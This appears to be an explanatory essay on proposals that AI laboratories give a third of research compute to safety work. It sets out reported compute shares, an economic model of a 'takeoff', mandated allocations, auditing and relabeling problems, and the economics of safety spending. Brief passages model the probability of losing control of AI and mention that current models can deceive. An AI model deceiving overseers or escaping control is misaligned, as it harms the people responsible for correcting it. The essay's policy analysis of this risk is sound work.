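In October 2026, Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to Bengio's LawZero, a large sum by comparison. It would equal a third of the two countries' public spending on AI research only if together they spent no more than about $600 million over the life of the commitment. Even so, grants of this size can change a small field quickly.

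The table below collects the figures, with the direction in which each is likely to mislead someone checking the one-third call.

| Measure | Who counted | Figure | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of Anthropic's research compute, 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic, as reported by IT之家 | About 6% | Too low if dual-purpose work counts; misses effort that needs few chips |
| Safety share of research compute at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Chinese laboratories | Nobody | None public | Unknown |
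| Safety share of any frontier laboratory's research spending | Nobody | None public | Unknown; Anthropic's is probably below a third |
| Anthropic's research compute, 2025 | Epoch AI | $4.1 billion of $9.7 billion in expenses | Based on projections; safety not separated |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | Anthropic, as reported by EconoTimes | $8.945 billion | Far too broad; safety not separated |
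| Safety staff | Olson | About one planeload | Depends on which jobs count; no total for all researchers |
| Safety share of AI publications, whole field | The *Science* authors; Georgetown | 1–3%; about 2% | Dated; mostly universities |
| Safety share of company publications | *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* | Falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind | Too high where capability work stays secret; too low for Anthropic, whose alignment blog is missing |
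| US AI Safety Institute's annual budget, 2024 | University of Oxford | $10 million | Too low for all federal safety research |
| Canadian and German funding for LawZero, 2026 | Bengio | More than $200 million | One recipient; no national total |

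## Whether a one-third share could be reached and enforced

If Anthropic's week in July was typical, safety research gets 6 of every 100 units of the company's research compute. To reach a third without adding chips, Anthropic would have to raise safety's share to 33.3 units, about 5.6 times as much, and cut everything else by 29%, from 94 units to 66.7. It could instead keep the other 94 units and add chips only for safety. Safety would then need 47 units, which would increase the total by 41%, to 141 units.

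A 41% increase is easier for a company that grows as fast as Anthropic. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculated from the company's stock-market filing that its compute and infrastructure expense quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, equivalent to doubling every six months. If research compute grew at that rate, it would increase by 41% in about three months. Anthropic could therefore reach and keep a one-third share by giving safety all its new research chips for one quarter and a third of those it added afterwards. Capability research would keep its existing chips but miss three months of growth. Spending is an imperfect guide to the number of chips, however, and few companies grow this quickly. Safety researchers might also struggle to find good uses for nearly eight times as much compute within three months.

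### Required shares

The one-third call is voluntary, but some proposals from 2026 would require companies to set compute aside. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that the US government require AI companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. Both percentages are of total compute, so at most 30% could go to research, and at least five-sixths of that would be for safety.

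One-third of research compute is a much milder target than one-third of all compute. For a company that uses 45% of its chips to serve customers, it comes to about 18% of the total. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of around 5%, and it recommended pilots at 5–20%, so 18% falls near the top of the pilot range. The group was confident about pacing aggressively only from around the time AI fully automates software engineering.

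The customer minimum also has loopholes. A laboratory could sell an outside firm access to its model, then buy the training data the firm generates with it. It could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The group would ban both practices and have auditors look for them.

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) preferred a conditional approach in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff out of that research and into spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. Work on society's resilience to AI would count, as would work on the models. A company below the threshold could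 keep its safety share at 6%, so this plan doesn't serve the one-third proposal's aim of doing the research before the danger arrives.

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among democracies, and finally coordinating worldwide. He wanted companies to use the time gained by slowing down for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing. The list does not include a minimum share for safety research. The White House accord that six companies signed in September also sets no amount of compute for safety, as Gan pointed out.

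### Who would give up the compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asked whether extra compute for safety research should come from capability research or from customers. The model covers one laboratory during a "takeoff", the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at almost everything. At the start, capability research gets 50% of the compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%. Total compute doubles every six months, and research speeds up as the AI doing it improves. If the laboratory keeps the initial split, the takeoff lasts 18 months.

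The pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving its share slows it to 71 per cent of its former pace. Half of safety learning initially comes from studying models the laboratory has deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of all compute, which starts at 5 per cent. If that share is *s* per cent, safety learning runs at ½ + ½√(*s*/5) times its starting speed. What the laboratory learns accumulates and reduces all later risk.

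Gan cited the one-third call without working out its effects, but they can be calculated from the formulas. Capability and safety research together use 55% of the compute. If safety's share rises to a third of that, or 18.3% of all compute, at the expense of capability research, learning runs about 46% faster. Capability research falls from 50% to 36.7% of all compute, which multiplies its pace by *m* = √(36.7/50), or 0.856. The takeoff lasts 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/*m*) months, where 1.83 is a constant fitted to the 18-month baseline. This gives 19.8 months, a delay of about 1.8 months.

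If the extra compute for safety comes from customers' share, capability research keeps its 50% and nothing is delayed. Safety then needs 25% of all compute to be a third of the research total, which cuts customers' share from 45% to 25%. In the model, the value of customers' compute is also proportional to its square root, so they lose 1 − √(25/45), or about 25%, of the value of their services during the takeoff.

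The table compares the two cases. Its one-third columns are new calculations from the formulas, not results that Gan published.

| | Starting split | Capability research pays | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research, share of all compute | 50% | 36.7% | 50% |
| Safety research | 5% | 18.3% | 25% |
| Customers | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Speed of safety learning | 1 | 1.46 | 1.62 |
| Length of takeoff | 18 months | 19.8 months | 18 months |
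| Services customers lose, as a share of 18 months' worth | None | 18–33% | 25% |
| Probability of losing control of AI | 75% (assumed) | 47% | 46% |

The probabilities in the last row depend on assumed inputs. Gan took the 75% starting risk from an example by the AI Futures Project, and set the productivity of safety research to match the group's guess that a careful regime could lower the risk to 40%. With a starting risk of 25% and the guess scaled to match, either version of the one-third share lowers the risk to about 12%. The large fall comes from the assumptions, so the model can't show that a one-third share would prevent a catastrophe. It is more useful for comparing the two ways of paying, which reduce risk by almost the same amount.

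Whether customers lose less when the compute comes from capability research or from their own services depends mostly on what happens to the capability researchers' chips once the takeoff ends. If those chips can serve customers immediately, finishing late delays that extra service, and taking the compute from capability research loses customers 33% of 18 months' services. If the chips can't serve customers, the loss is only 18%, because customers lose only some months of better models. For a smaller increase, to 14.8% of all compute, Gan found that customers lose less when the compute comes from their services if they can use more than 63.5% of the laboratory's compute after the takeoff.

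The starting split of compute also matters. When capability research has more than 64% of the compute, slowing it slightly does so little harm that the compute for safety should come from it in either case. Anthropic's filing shows that at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, so Gan concluded that the company should take the compute for extra safety work from capability research. This is reasonable but uncertain, because the rest of the spending also covers free users, safety research and the company's internal use of its models.

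Gan also found that safety compute is most useful early in the takeoff, when more risk lies ahead. Suppose the laboratory can change its split once during the takeoff, and customers can lose no more than 11.5% of their services. The best plan that takes the added safety compute from customer services then gives safety 25.8% of all compute at first and 5% later. The initial allocation equals 34% of research compute, almost exactly the one-third share, and lasts about 12 of the 18 months. This plan lowers the assumed risk to 52%, compared with 58% for a constant share with the same loss of customer services. A permanent one-third minimum would rule out the plan because safety's share later falls below that level.

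### Checking what counts

Safety research can also make AI more powerful, which might defeat the purpose of funding it. The AI Futures Project assumed that 25 units of safety compute would advance capabilities as much as 5 units of capability research. Suppose this holds for Anthropic, and everything except safety is capability research. Of every 100 units of compute, 94 now go to capabilities and 6 to safety, which adds the equivalent of 1.2 units of capability research. If safety's share rose to a third of a fixed total, capability research would get 66.7 units and safety would add the equivalent of 6.7. Effective capability effort would fall by 23%, compared with 29% if safety research did not advance capabilities at all. The spillover would cancel the whole reduction only if each unit of safety research advanced capabilities as much as a unit of capability research. But if the company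 reached a third by adding chips for safety, without taking any from capability research, effective capability effort would rise by about 9%.

Companies might also relabel their work to meet a required share. Anthropic could go from 6% to a third by reclassifying about 27% of its total research as safety, and OpenAI's 20% pledge showed how easily a company can broaden what counts as safety. The AI Futures Project doubted that a regulator could tell safety from capability research, since most projects mix the two and the company knows far more about them. It proposed enforcing publication of the research in the safety allocation instead. A company that hid capability research there would bear the full cost and share the results with its competitors.

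Publication would probably deter the worst abuses, but it could make the safety research less useful. A company that fears leaks may keep its best models and code out of any experiment it has to publish, even though those most need study. The group would let companies withhold some details, such as a model's architecture, and ask auditors to approve further exceptions. Publishing also does little to stop a company from filling its quota with cheap, dull projects that help nobody.

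Someone also has to verify that the compute went where the company reported. Dean and Larsen proposed that companies log every job with the chip-hours it used, but argued that these logs alone would not stop a determined company from cheating. They thought extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of compute, auditors could easily distinguish a 6% safety share from 33%, but not 30% from 33%. The records would take some work to create, since Anthropic, in a filing quoted by Gan, describes planning compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

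Evaluators already working inside companies could check the spending. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, and Anthropic has begun to admit some voluntarily. But a company that invites evaluators can presumably dismiss them, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A legal requirement would answer much of this criticism if the government chose the auditors and could punish false reports.

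### People, rivals and results

Even an honest company might struggle to spend the money well. In Gan's model, 3.7 times as much safety compute makes learning only 46% faster, and a shortage of trained researchers could make the returns worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a fellowship programme that drew more than 3,700 applicants. That shows plenty of interest, but the programme trains people to develop policy in several fields, so the number of applicants doesn't show that laboratories could hire enough people to run experiments on large models.

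Using AI to do safety research is a better answer to the shortage of researchers. Fist and colleagues described an experiment on an open safety problem in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar five to seven days improved it by 23%. This was a single problem with a score the models could work to raise, and many safety questions have no such score. Still, if models can do even part of the work, a laboratory can use compute to do more safety research without waiting for universities to train more people.

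Better models also give researchers more to study. Amodei argued that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone in any serious way, whereas researchers can learn a lot from current models about what goes wrong. His argument makes the case for spending a third stronger now than it was in 2023.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited the US National Institutes of Health as an example for public funders. The agency's grants increased biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. This is encouraging for public research funding in general, but biotechnology had a large academic workforce to hire from, so the result may not carry over to AI safety and ethics. Raising the share in steps would let funders judge the quality of the extra projects.

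Competition is a more serious obstacle for companies. The economist Charles Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that each laboratory thinks the race will continue whatever it does and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it concludes that it should keep racing. A company could keep its technical position by taking the compute for safety and ethics work from customers instead of capability research, but it would lose revenue and eventually be able to buy fewer chips.

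A leading company may be able to tolerate the delay from acting alone. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to PBS News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That is only slightly less than the 1.8-month delay that a one-third share would cause over an entire takeoff in Gan's model. But one delay is much easier to accept than a permanent rule, and Gan did not model how rivals would respond.

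A requirement on all American laboratories would remove most of the disadvantage at home. It would not cover Chinese laboratories, but the AI Futures Project put the US lead at four to eight months. The project also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, partly because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. A 1.8-month delay is shorter than either estimate. Fist and colleagues also suggested that the government subsidize compute for companies' alignment teams, which would help cautious companies without forcing any company to slow down.

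Enforcing a minimum share for safety would not guarantee results. Gan tested a rule that gives safety 14.5% of all compute, nearly triple the starting share, under different assumptions about how well safety research works. In a pessimistic case, where the research is unproductive, applies poorly to stronger models and advances capabilities, the rule lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 98.6% to 98.1%.

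The AI Futures Project would ideally have regulators limit risk directly, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk and a legal maximum of perhaps 1% a month. A laboratory could then comply by using a safer but less efficient design, which a spending target would not reward. The group conceded that 1% is enormous compared with the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures per hour of flight. It also worried that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could use the judgements to punish firms it disliked. A spending share is a cruder measure, but an auditor can check it without agreeing with the company on how dangerous its model is. A spending share makes most sense as a minimum alongside risk limits, at least until the assessors have a track record.

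### Why a third and not some other share

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives the best-known economic estimate of how much to spend on AI risk. Economists infer the value people place on their lives from what they will pay to avoid small risks of death. By this measure, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's economic output per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. Jones then used a model that accounts for how well the spending works, and found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in most scenarios, even with no value placed on future generations.

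For the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, more than thirty times Anthropic's total spending in 2025. If Jones is right, a third of the laboratories' research budgets may be far too little, and most of the money would have to come from elsewhere, such as the tax on AI chips that Jones has suggested. But Jones's estimate is a share of national output, so it would not rise with the laboratories' research budgets, as a one-third share would.

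A break-even calculation can show that serious spending on safety is worthwhile, but not which share is best. Jones values a life at about $10 million. One-third of Anthropic's 2025 research budget was at most $2.33 billion. With about 340 million Americans, a reduction of less than one in a million in each person's risk of death would justify spending that sum. Spending a tenth or half of the budget would also require only a very small reduction. Choosing between a tenth, a third and a half requires knowing how much the last dollar spent on safety achieves and what society loses when that dollar leaves capability research.

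Gan's model includes both effects, and the safety share it supports depends on how much society will give up. If customers bear the loss and the share stays constant, a regulator willing to sacrifice up to 11.5% of customers' services during the takeoff can give safety about 23% of research compute. If the limit is 34.5%, the share rises to 38%. One-third is the right share for someone who would give up about a quarter of those services, if the model is correct about the returns to safety research, which nobody has measured.
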